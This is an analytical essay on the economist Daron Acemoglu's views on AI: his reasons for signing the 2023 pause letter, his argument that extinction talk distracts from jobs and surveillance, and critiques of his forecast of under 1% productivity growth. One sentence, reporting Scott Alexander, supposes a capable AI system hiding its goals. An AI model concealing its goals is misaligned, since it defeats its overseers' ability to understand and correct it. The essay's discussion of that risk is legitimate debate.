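# Daron Acemoglu on AI: the 2023 pause letter, the productivity forecast and the statements since

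## The 2023 pause letter and why Acemoglu signed it

Daron Acemoglu is an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how political institutions and technology shape growth and wages. He signed the March 2023 open letter that called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. He signed because of concerns about the AI that companies were already selling and what they were using it for. Many readers took the letter as a warning that machines might one day escape human control, but Acemoglu did not expect that to happen. That April he told David Price, in the interview *Daron Acemoglu* (2023), "I'm not worried about artificial general intelligence coming and taking over humanity." Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do essentially all the mental tasks that people do.

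Acemoglu grew up in Turkey, partly under a military dictatorship, and says this drew him to questions about democracy and growth. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), he and James Robinson argued that countries are rich or poor mainly because of their institutions, and much less because of climate or natural resources. He shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Robinson and Simon Johnson for "studies of how institutions are formed and affect prosperity" (citation in Social Science Bites, *Daron Acemoglu on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). His work with Pascual Restrepo on automation is more relevant here. Their framework separates automation, in which machines or software take over tasks that workers did, from new tasks, meaning work that did not exist before a technology and that needs people. In that framework, whether workers gain from a technology depends heavily on how many new tasks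 come with it.

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, dated its letter 22 March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. Under the proposal, labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check.

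The institute described the dangers in four questions. Should we let machines fill our information channels with propaganda? Should we automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones"? Should we build nonhuman minds that might outnumber, outsmart and replace us? Should we risk losing control of our civilisation? The next sentence could have come from Acemoglu himself: "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." The footnotes mix the same concerns, listing Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more capable than people, alongside a study of how language models might affect the labour market.

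Acemoglu had no part in the wording. The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, and the other signatories learned of it only when asked to sign, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). By 29 March it had more than 1,100 names, and Kahn's (2023) report in *Fortune* led with Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Pranksters added some false names in the first days, but Acemoglu confirmed to Price that he had signed, and the institute listed him among the prominent signatories.

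### The reasons he gave

The letter came up when Price, interviewing Acemoglu for the magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, asked which policies would make AI friendlier to workers. Acemoglu said he wanted rules on how companies develop, roll out and use large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, but was not arguing for stopping these models or AI in general. He offered the pause as an example because, he said, "this rollout is speeding ahead of our understanding in the regulatory framework" and "locking in a particular direction".

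Acemoglu's summary of the letter was slightly broader than the letter itself. He described a pause on "the further training and the development of large language models", to last until "we understand where we're heading". The institute had asked for a pause only on training runs that would produce something more powerful than GPT-4, and it left the development of smaller models alone. He may just have been speaking loosely on the phone, but the difference matters in judging whether the pause would have addressed his complaint.

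Acemoglu used "direction" to mean a choice that he thought was still open. Companies could use AI to eliminate or sideline workers, or to give them new things to do. He saw several forces pushing towards the first. Since the field's founding conference at Dartmouth in 1956, researchers have won status by matching human abilities. The largest funders are companies like Google and Microsoft. Business leaders in rich countries had, in his view, come to prefer relying on digital tools to relying on people. He did not spell out how a direction becomes locked in, but these forces suggest that changing course gets harder the longer careers, budgets and workplaces form around replacing people.

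Acemoglu had some evidence from a workplace-level study of nearly all online job vacancies in the United States, which he conducted with David Autor, Jonathon Hazell and Restrepo. They found that hiring for AI skills took off around 2015 and 2016, chiefly in workplaces with fairly simple tasks that AI could take over. The finding fits his argument, and he said that it confirmed a suspicion he had from earlier waves of automation. He also volunteered that the data predate large language models and so provide no evidence about ChatGPT or GPT-4, which he expected to behave differently in some respects. For the systems the letter was about, his claim therefore rested on incentives and history, which are reasonable grounds for worry but weaker grounds for saying that AI's direction was already becoming fixed.

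Price remarked that economic arguments for regulating AI were rare compared with arguments about long-term threats. Acemoglu answered that the arguments about long-term threats "really confuse the debate", a view he would soon set out at length in a book.

### Whether other signatories thought like him

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two MIT students, asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find and nearly every early signatory with an MIT connection, expecting more replies from people who shared their MIT email domain. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They spoke with 21 people and also collected written answers through online forms. Acemoglu is not among the contributors they thank by name, but some contributors stayed anonymous.

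Almost nobody signed the letter hoping for an actual six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he saw the letter as a first public statement from many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but saw that the names on the letter would attract attention. The recurring motive was to send a signal. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to be careful, Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators, and others wanted the public to notice.

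By the students' account, a large majority of the signatories they interviewed did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario. A few did fear it. James Koppel, a software researcher, held that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build it. Most interviewees brought up lost jobs, and several also worried about power concentrating in a handful of companies. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a similar case, a colleague in academic AI who had long doubted the doom scenarios but signed anyway.

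So it was not unusual for a signatory in this group to want regulation, worry about work and not fear a takeover. The argument about the direction of the technology seems to be Acemoglu's own. Struckman and Kupiec sorted the concerns they heard under headings such as misinformation, misuse, job displacement and environmental harm, and none covers the idea that the same technology could have been built to create work instead of removing it.

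The study can't support much more than that. It was a course assignment without peer review, and it acknowledges "an exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". One contributor, a former Microsoft executive, had not signed the letter. The study mostly reports how common each motive was with words like "several" and "many" instead of counts. People with reservations about the letter may also have been more willing than wholehearted supporters to spend half an hour explaining why they signed, which would make doubters overrepresented in the sample. The interviews show that other signatories had reservations, as Acemoglu did, but not how many of the tens of thousands did.

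### Would a pause have changed the direction?

Acemoglu's complaint was about the rollout of AI, but the letter proposed a pause in training. In its answers to questions, the institute said the pause implied no ban on AI research in general or on "the use of systems that have already been placed in the market". Even if every lab had complied, OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4, and any employer could have kept using it to cut staff.

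The best practical objection from the letter's critics was that a pause on new development would do nothing about the harms of models already in use. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed this out in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They also thought that development had shifted from building ever-larger models to connecting existing ones to thousands of applications. If they were right, the people building those applications would make the choice Acemoglu cared about, whether a tool replaces a clerk or helps one. A training pause might even have sped up that work, since companies would have had every reason to spend their idle research budgets on products.

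Acemoglu's own diagnosis can also be used to argue for a pause. If prestige and money both reward the race to match human abilities, and companies run that race by training the next, larger model, then pausing the training interrupts the reward. A pause that binds every company also relieves each of the fear that a rival will get ahead. And if regulators are behind, a pause gives them some time to catch up.

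The institute's list of tasks for the pause included new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm caused by AI, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. The institute also wanted research refocused on making systems more "accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". None of those eight adjectives concerns whether a system makes a worker more capable. When Price asked for policies, Acemoglu named different ones: limits on the free collection of data by large companies, room for business models other than digital advertising, and above all a change in the incentives of researchers and leading firms. Those would take years, and the institute conceded that even its own, more modest list would need longer than six months.

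Given Acemoglu's reasons for signing, the pause makes sense as a way to buy time and get attention. It was a weak way to change the direction of AI, because it did not affect existing models and the accompanying programme did not address the choice between automation and new tasks. Acemoglu did not claim otherwise. He called no policy a silver bullet and mentioned the pause as one example among several.

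### What a signature lends

The sharper criticism was that signing did harm. Kapoor and Narayanan called the letter "criti-hype", criticism that inflates the thing it criticises. The institute had accepted OpenAI's account of GPT-4 as competitive with people at general tasks, and Kapoor and Narayanan thought this helped the companies by portraying them as makers of "otherworldly tools". Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, so the charge that the letter exaggerated AI's capabilities now looks weak, but the claim that such talk serves the companies does not depend on how good the models are. The charge of hype fits Acemoglu especially poorly, since a year later he forecast that AI would add less than 1% to productivity over ten years.

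Others objected to the institute's longtermism, the view that the welfare of the enormous number of people who may live in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. A longtermist may therefore rank a small risk of extinction above large harms today. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* that longtermists had promoted AGI as humanity's saviour and then become frightened by the speed of progress. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the institute had cited, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter pushed "a set of priorities and a narrative on AI" that suited the institute's supporters. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that both short-term and long-term risks should be taken seriously.

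Acemoglu agreed with much of what these critics said, though they disagreed about whether to sign. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, worried that a few companies would dominate the market and that creative workers would lose their jobs, and she thought the letter distracted from enforcing rules now. Mitchell and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of large language models that is the first work cited in the letter's footnotes, responded in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They called for regulation aimed at transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They also wrote that the race to build larger models is "not a preordained path" but "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", and that people should build "machines that work for us" (longer extracts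 appear in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*). Acemoglu told Price much the same thing that spring, saying the field should have aimed from the beginning at useful machines, not intelligent ones.

The obvious defence is that a signature endorses a demand, which people may support for many reasons. The institute made this argument about its own signatories, who did not all agree with it "a hundred percent". Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, told Struckman and Kupiec that signing such a document means weighing it up and deciding whether "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe". By that standard Acemoglu had good grounds to sign, because two of the letter's four questions and its line about unelected tech leaders were close to his own concerns.

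The defence is logically sound, but it works less well in public because few readers ask each signatory for reasons. Acemoglu gave his in a regional central bank's magazine, while the letter made front pages around the world with Musk's name on it. Struckman and Kupiec observed that expert names gave the letter the credibility that made it famous, but the experts themselves were treated as a general category of supporters. The economics writer Noah Smith made a related point on his blog Noahpinion in July 2026. He explained that he would not sign a later statement on AI, which Acemoglu had signed, because his name would end up attached to proposals he had not seen.

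No pause followed. Six months later, Albergotti (2023) wrote in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had only adopted AI faster, and a later retrospective in The Decoder found no effect on the industry's pace. Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. He had wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and he was delighted that the US Senate had held hearings and that politicians were suddenly asking questions. If that was the aim, the letter succeeded, but in the same interview Tegmark went on to discuss forecasts of AGI by 2026 and human extinction, topics that Acemoglu considered a distraction.

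## Power and Progress and the case against extinction talk

Acemoglu regards talk of extinction as a distraction because of his theory of why technologies turn out as they do. He and Simon Johnson, another MIT economist, set out the theory in *Power and Progress*, published in May 2023, two months after the pause letter. Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) attack the "productivity bandwagon", their name for the belief that when technology improves, productivity rises and workers benefit. They accept that this has sometimes happened but deny that it happens by itself.

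### When workers gain from machines

The weak link is between productivity and wages. Employers bid up wages when one more worker would add a lot to output, but new machinery can raise output per worker without raising what an extra worker would add. Suppose a mill needs only two attendants to watch its machines. Output per worker is very high, but a third attendant would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one or to pay the first two more. New tasks change this because they give an extra worker something useful to do.

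The British cotton industry went through both situations. Inventors mechanised spinning first, and hand-weavers benefited because yarn became cheap and somebody still had to weave it, according to a brief from the MIT Stone Center (2026), to which Acemoglu and Johnson belong. Then the power loom took over weaving too. Cotton became one of the largest sectors of the economy, yet weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, as Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) point out in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. Workers more generally waited even longer, "almost a hundred years" according to *Live Long and Prosper*, Loungani's (2023) review of *Power and Progress*. Acemoglu told Price that the Luddites, the textile workers who smashed machines, were right that weavers had lost out. Some lost their jobs, and others moved into factories for longer hours and lower pay.

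Factories that adopted electrical machinery a century later treated workers much better, which Acemoglu attributes to the new tasks they created. Owners reorganised production around the new machines rather than just swapping one source of power for another. Production became more complex, so they needed people to tend, repair and design the equipment, along with engineers and office staff. Henry Ford's car plants are his main example. According to Next Big Idea Club's summary of *Power and Progress*, car-making also created work among suppliers and in the businesses that grew up around driving, and the strong demand for labour helped trade unions to form. The unions then pressed Ford for higher wages and protections, and he became a zealous opponent of them.

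The comparison is better evidence of what happened than of why. Ford's workers in the 1930s could vote and strike, while most weavers in 1820 could not vote, and the law banned them from forming unions until 1824. So this history can't separate the effects of new tasks and bargaining power, and Acemoglu and Johnson think workers need both. It is also doubtful that anyone set out to create the new tasks. The economist Joshua Gans, in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, notes that electricity raised productivity substantially only after businesses had changed whole systems around it, which took decades. The new occupations look like a by-product of that change, which weakens the case that such occupations can be created on purpose.

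Acemoglu and Johnson think people's choices determine the outcome of new technology, and that those choices usually follow the interests and beliefs of whoever holds power. Medieval windmills enriched the aristocracy and clergy while peasants remained forced labourers. Eli Whitney's cotton gin made enslavers richer and intensified slavery in the American South. Beliefs can do as much damage as greed. Ferdinand de Lesseps, a hero after the Suez Canal, pushed his own plan for a canal in Panama, where 22,000 people died. Acemoglu, Alex He and Daniel le Maire found a milder modern case in Denmark and the United States. Managers who had been to business school cut wages relative to their competitors, apparently because they believed that serving shareholders was both more efficient and more just.

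Acemoglu and Johnson think AI will probably continue a bad stretch that began around 1980, in which firms automated a great deal, created too few new tasks and faced weaker unions. They worry particularly about "so-so automation", such as the self-checkout till, which moves work from cashiers to customers without making anyone much more productive. To change this, they want people to stop deferring to technology executives, unions and civic groups to regain the strength to push back, and governments to redirect technology towards tools that add to what people can do.

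### Why he thinks extinction talk misleads

On this theory, companies and governments decide what AI does to people, so people should watch them rather than watch for a machine takeover. Acemoglu also objects to treating the path of AI as fixed. When Price asked how workers should adapt, he replied that the question assumes "an already-happening avalanche with a given direction", and that people should first ask what type of AI they want. He thought science fiction had conditioned people to imagine humanlike machines competing with humans.

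That complaint fits some people who fear extinction better than others. It fits someone who predicts the year of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at essentially all mental tasks) and asks how to survive it, because that person treats the path as given. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, asked laboratories to stop, which assumes they could.

Acemoglu objected to the attention paid to superintelligence before ChatGPT was released. In a 2021 Washington Post article, he named Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell among those who had warned of a superintelligence running amok, and argued that we should be afraid "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now". He wrote about lost jobs, the surveillance of Uyghurs in China and damage to democratic debate. He urged readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence" and, in a passage quoted by MIT News, asked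 whether AI would "displace and monitor humans" or complement them.

His academic paper "Harms of AI", from the same year, covers similar ground more cautiously. It deals with excessive automation, the decay of political discussion and companies that use personal data to manipulate customers. Acemoglu conceded that there was not yet conclusive evidence that these harms were imminent or substantial. But he reasoned much as people who worry about superintelligence do, and wanted to understand the harms before they became hard to reverse.

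The blogger Scott Alexander replied to the newspaper article in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* (2021). He reduced its argument to "AI is dangerous now, so it can't be dangerous later", and compared this to telling people not to worry about famine in 2100 because climate change is already causing hurricanes. He also thought the evidence of present harm was weak. The best support for the claim about jobs was Acemoglu's own study of online vacancies, which found that workplaces that adopted AI cut their hiring for non-AI jobs, but found no discernible effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries.

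Alexander is right about the logic, but he was a little unfair in writing that the article contained no argument against fearing superintelligence. Acemoglu did give one reason, that AI capabilities "do not involve anything close to true reasoning". That was a respectable ground for thinking superintelligence remote in 2021, but it no longer holds. Acemoglu himself told Fortune (2026) that you would need "your head in the sand" to think AI is now a stochastic parrot, a system that merely recombines text it has seen, and he praised the proofs that models were producing.

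Alexander's objection doesn't refute the point about scarce attention, though. You can grant that superintelligence might be dangerous and still think that legislators, who will pass few laws on AI, should start with jobs and surveillance. Alexander partly answers this by arguing that some research serves both concerns. Methods for finding out how a parole algorithm reaches its decisions might later reveal whether a far more capable system was hiding its goals. That is plausible for technical work, but shared research does little for union rights or tax reform, where Acemoglu wants the attention to go. Acemoglu's argument is also incomplete, because how much attention extinction deserves depends on how likely it is, and he told Price that he was not worried but gave no estimate.

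In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Acemoglu is not among the signatories displayed under the center's *Statement on AI Risk*, but the page has more names behind a button, and a missing name doesn't show whether he was asked to sign. Moshe Vardi, who had disagreed with almost every line of the pause letter, signed the statement. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, denied that extinction risk competes with AI's other risks. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* he said that governments and industry should confront the threat to human existence while also grappling with misinformation and malicious use.

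### Does one fear crowd out another?

Researchers can test this directly, at least in individuals. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split evenly between the United States and Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

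The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, raising their rating of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third studies. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first study they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points, though this effect weakened in the third. Participants in the third study rated present harms as more likely than existential ones regardless of which headlines they had read.

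One result did support Acemoglu's argument. In the second study, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. The larger third study found no such difference, so the earlier result may well have been due to chance.

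This is good evidence against the idea that frightening people about the far future makes them forget the present, but it bears less on Acemoglu's version of the worry. Participants read five headlines and answered on rating scales, so they could rate one danger higher without rating another lower. A legislator planning a session or a foundation dividing a budget has to make trade-offs, and *Power and Progress* is mostly about people with that kind of influence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly finds that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

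Campaigners may have a different reason to talk about jobs. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, but that concern rises when messages are about work, relationships or mental health. If they are right, extinction talk is mostly failing to hold the public's attention, rather than drawing it away from jobs.

### Can anyone steer technology?

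Acemoglu's complaint about misdirected attention depends on there being a better use for it, and he proposes redirecting technology. Noah Smith, in his *Book review* of *Power and Progress*, doubted that anyone can do this. He argued that nobody knows before an invention exists whether it will replace workers or assist them, so a panel of experts set up to decide would be guessing. He repeated the objection in 2026 with two examples. James Watt could not have foreseen most uses of steam power, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted the end of human radiologists, whose hiring and salaries then boomed. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution was harsher about an economists' statement that Acemoglu had signed that year. He said that the people who steered nuclear power "destroyed it", according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

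To steer towards something, you have to be able to recognise it. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, define pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort new technologies into five kinds, mostly with examples from an electrician's work:

| What the technology does | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Pro-worker? |
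|---|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at their existing tasks | Electric cable stripper | May rise or fall | Unclear |
| Makes existing machines better | Lighter, faster cable stripper | May rise or fall | Unclear |
| Automates tasks | Cable-installing robot | Falls | No |
| Lets less expert workers do expert tasks | Blood oximeter | Newcomers gain, incumbents may lose | Unclear |
| Creates new tasks | Ethernet and fibre optics | Rises | Yes |

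Some cases are easy to judge afterwards. Delivery workers in China have to phone customers to get into buildings, which puts workers with impaired hearing at a disadvantage. In 2024 one platform added a chatbot that converts between speech and text. Hearing-impaired workers had received worse customer reviews than their colleagues before the change, and they performed better after it.

Other cases are much harder, and Acemoglu and colleagues come close to conceding Smith's point. They compare an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their jobs with Flex, the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses drivers. They guess that the two use much the same technology and differ in what their designers intended. Employers might find the cleaners' assistant more profitable as a monitoring tool, and the three economists write that they have "no means to forecast which model will win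 out over the longer run". Joshua Gans was annoyed by the paper and wrote that after reading it he was not sure anyone knows what pro-worker AI is.

Acemoglu and Johnson cite renewable energy as proof that societies can redirect technology, since public pressure and government policy helped to bring its cost down. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because the effects of an AI assistant depend on who controls it. An employer can use one to help a cleaner or to police her, whereas a solar panel produces electricity without burning fuel whoever owns it, so governments knew what they were paying for.

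Acemoglu's better reply is that several of his policies don't require anyone to judge inventions. American firms pay payroll tax on the people they hire and get generous write-offs on equipment and software, so the tax code can make it profitable to replace a worker with a machine that is no more productive. Taxing labour and capital equally would remove that bias without requiring a forecast. A tax on digital advertising, which he and Johnson also favour, would make it less profitable to keep users hooked. Rights over data would give workers some claim on the know-how that companies use to train their systems.

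These measures are also a response to the suggestion that governments should leave the market alone. Managers sometimes automate to weaken their workers' bargaining position, and may do so even when it lowers total output, as long as profits rise. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have found that firms target automation at tasks whose workers earn more than they could elsewhere. If that pattern is common, the market is already pushing technology in a direction that neither workers nor customers would choose.

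Smith's objection has more force against public funding, because an official has to choose which projects to pay for. Acemoglu and colleagues would start with health care and education, which take about 18% and 6% of American GDP and employ huge numbers of people whose work depends on judgement. They also want the government to build up its own expertise in AI. But years after American patent examiners began using a search tool, Acemoglu and colleagues call it only tentatively pro-worker, because it might just be saving labour. A grant officer would have to judge in advance whether a tool was pro-worker. Funding demonstrations is easier because nobody has to predict the result. A government could pay for an AI teaching assistant in some schools, measure whether pupils learn more and whether the schools want more teachers or fewer, and drop the tool if the results are bad. A good trial result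 would not bind the next employer to use the tool in the same way, though.

The harder question is who would do the steering. Taxes and grants leave the decision with elected legislatures, and Acemoglu and colleagues also want workers to have a say. But *Power and Progress* argues that the powerful usually get their way until others organise against them. Technology companies have strong reasons to fight a tax on advertising or limits on data, so passing these policies would require much of the countervailing power they are meant to help build.

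## The forecast of less than 1% in ten years

Acemoglu fears that companies will use AI mainly to replace people, and doubts that this would make the economy much richer. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) in the United States by no more than 0.66% over ten years. TFP is output per combined unit of labour and capital. A bakery raises its TFP if it makes more bread with the same ovens and staff, but not if it makes more only because it bought another oven.

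Acemoglu was responding to much larger forecasts. In 2023 Goldman Sachs predicted that AI would add 7% to world GDP and 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for a decade. McKinsey thought AI and other automation together could add 1.5 to 3.4 points a year to GDP growth in advanced economies. Goldman's 1.5 points would compound to about 16% over ten years. That figure measures output per worker rather than TFP, but the difference in definitions doesn't explain the gap between 16% and less than 1%.

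### How he got to 0.66%

Acemoglu relies on Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result that the gain to the whole economy is roughly the share of output affected times the average cost saving in that share. If legal work makes up 2% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, the country can produce about 0.2% more with the same resources. The approximation works best for small changes.

To estimate the share of output affected, Acemoglu started with ratings by Eloundou and colleagues of how much of each task AI could perform. Tasks count as exposed if AI could in principle do a large part of them, whether or not using it would be profitable. Weighted by wages, exposed tasks make up 20% of work in the United States. Svanberg and colleagues had estimated that using AI would be profitable for 23% of exposed tasks. Multiplying the two percentages gives 4.6% of the economy.

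For the saving, he averaged two experiments. Customer support staff with an AI assistant got through 14% more work, and professionals writing with ChatGPT were 40% faster, which averages to 27%. But wages are only part of what a task costs. With labour's share of costs at 0.535, a 27% saving on labour becomes a 14.4% saving overall. The full sum is:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

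The April 2024 draft gave a figure of 0.71%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The same calculation gives 0.71% with a labour share of 0.57, so a revised labour share probably explains the change. The journal *Economic Policy* published the final version in 2025.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In harder tasks the right decision depends heavily on context, and there is no objective measure of success, so AI mostly has to learn by copying what people do. He guesses that at most 73% of exposed tasks are easy and that savings in the others will be about a quarter as large, though he calls these assumptions speculative. They lower the total to 0.53%.

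Acemoglu expects GDP to rise more than TFP because firms will also invest in equipment. He puts the GDP gain at 0.93% to 1.16%, or up to 1.56% if AI leads to as much investment as earlier automation did. The extra investment comes out of consumption, though, so people's welfare rises less than GDP does.

He also considers a case in which AI raises GDP but leaves people worse off, because some of the new work it makes possible is harmful, such as producing deepfakes or addictive social media. He uses a study of Instagram and TikTok, which found that many users would pay to use the apps as long as others do, but would prefer that nobody used them. In the study, $53 of monthly revenue per user comes with $19 of harm. If such activity added 2% to GDP, welfare would fall by 0.72%. This is his shakiest number because it assumes that harmful uses of AI resemble social media, and he calls it very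 speculative.

### What drives the result

The estimate is the product of four numbers, so doubling any one of them doubles the estimate. The calculations below are illustrations, not forecasts, and each keeps Acemoglu's other inputs unchanged.

| Change to the inputs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| Exposed tasks are 40% of the economy, not 20% | 1.3% |
| All exposed tasks pay to automate | 2.9% |
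| All exposed tasks pay, and labour savings are 50% | 5.4% |
| AI does all the labour in exposed tasks for free | 10.7% |

The 23% is the figure least relevant to language models, because Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision. A camera system installed for one job has very different costs from a language model that an office already subscribes to. The 27% is dated because it is based on tools from 2020 to 2023.

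The 20% may involve a misreading. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Arnon (2025) points out that Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five bands and gave the bands evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. The middle band, with a score of 0.5, holds tasks of which AI could do 50% to 90%. Acemoglu took the score to mean exactly 50% and left the band out, so he counted only tasks that AI could do at least 90% of. Arnon, whose reading of the scores seems to be right, includes the middle band and gets 40%.

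### What he left out

Critics have objected even more to what the calculation omits. Acemoglu counts the tasks that AI takes over and those in which it helps workers. He leaves out new tasks, improvements to work that machines already do (which he calls the deepening of automation), and faster science. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats these omissions as his paper's "chief sin".

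Acemoglu ignores deeper automation because, he says, generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. The reply argues that transformers, the model design behind chatbots, also help to train robots, drive cars and catch credit card fraud. It adds that much of the growth of the second industrial revolution came from better steel, electricity and machine tools in work that was already mechanised. The omission is hard to defend because Acemoglu says his numbers apply to all AI, but his reason covers only generative AI.

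Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could raise productivity by more than cost savings do. He leaves the good ones out of his forecast because creating them does not seem to be the focus of current AI research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* complains that he still estimates the effect of the bad ones. But his reason for leaving out the good ones follows from the argument of *Power and Progress*, and it makes the forecast partly a prediction about what companies will choose to build. If they built pro-worker AI, as he advises, the forecast would be too low by his own reasoning.

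Acemoglu wrote that large scientific advances "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". He was less sure in an article that Fortune (2024) ran that August, where he admitted "a huge degree of uncertainty" and accepted that models might suddenly do far more than 4.6% of tasks, or revolutionise research.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* also objects to holding results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fixed for a decade. It suggests that an exposure estimate made in 2018 would hardly have included graphic design. The objection is only partly fair. The basic estimate does hold the savings constant, but the exposure ratings allow for some expected improvements, and Acemoglu reports that the total would still be around 0.9% with cheaper chips, or with larger savings of the kind programmers have seen.

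### The same formula with other inputs

Several economists have since put their own numbers into Acemoglu's formula. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from his research centre, the MIT Stone Center, compares his inputs with those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) and with three scenarios from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026).

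| Estimate | Tasks exposed | Share of those where firms use AI | Saving | Labour share | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 60% | 0.7% in six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 60% | 3.1% in six years |
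| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 60% | 13.4% in six years |

Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, so their figure of 0.80 means that costs fall by about 55%. Aghion and Bunel's estimate is ten times Acemoglu's, although none of their inputs is more than three times his, because the inputs are multiplied together.

Korinek and colleagues wrote for the Anthropic Institute, part of an AI company with a stake in the subject, but they attach no probabilities to their scenarios. In their modest scenario, GDP is 1.6% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI. They describe this as only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate, but the gain arrives about four years sooner than in his forecast.

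Most other estimates fall between Acemoglu's and Aghion and Bunel's. Arnon assumes 40% exposure and savings that grow over time, keeps the 23% from computer vision, and projects that TFP will be 1.5% higher by 2035. The OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief follow Acemoglu's first step and estimate 0.3 to 0.9 points of TFP growth a year, according to their abstract as quoted by himaginary (2025) on the Japanese economics blog *奇跡か伝説か?*. An earlier version of their estimate was 0.25 to 0.6 points, according to a table of forecasts by Cunningham (2025). *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with one that Anthropic based on how people use its models. Both cover about the same number of tasks, but Anthropic's assumes that AI makes them 9 to 12 times faster, while Acemoglu's sources imply 1.2 to 1.6 times, so Anthropic's estimate is higher, at 0.7 to 1.2 points a year.

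*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) gives the highest figure from this method, about 20% in ten years. Merali had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do a professional task, either unaided or with one of 13 language models. Access to a model raised base earnings per minute by 81%, and each year of progress in the models cut task time by a further 8%. Merali projected that trend five years ahead and put a productivity gain of 175% into the formula.

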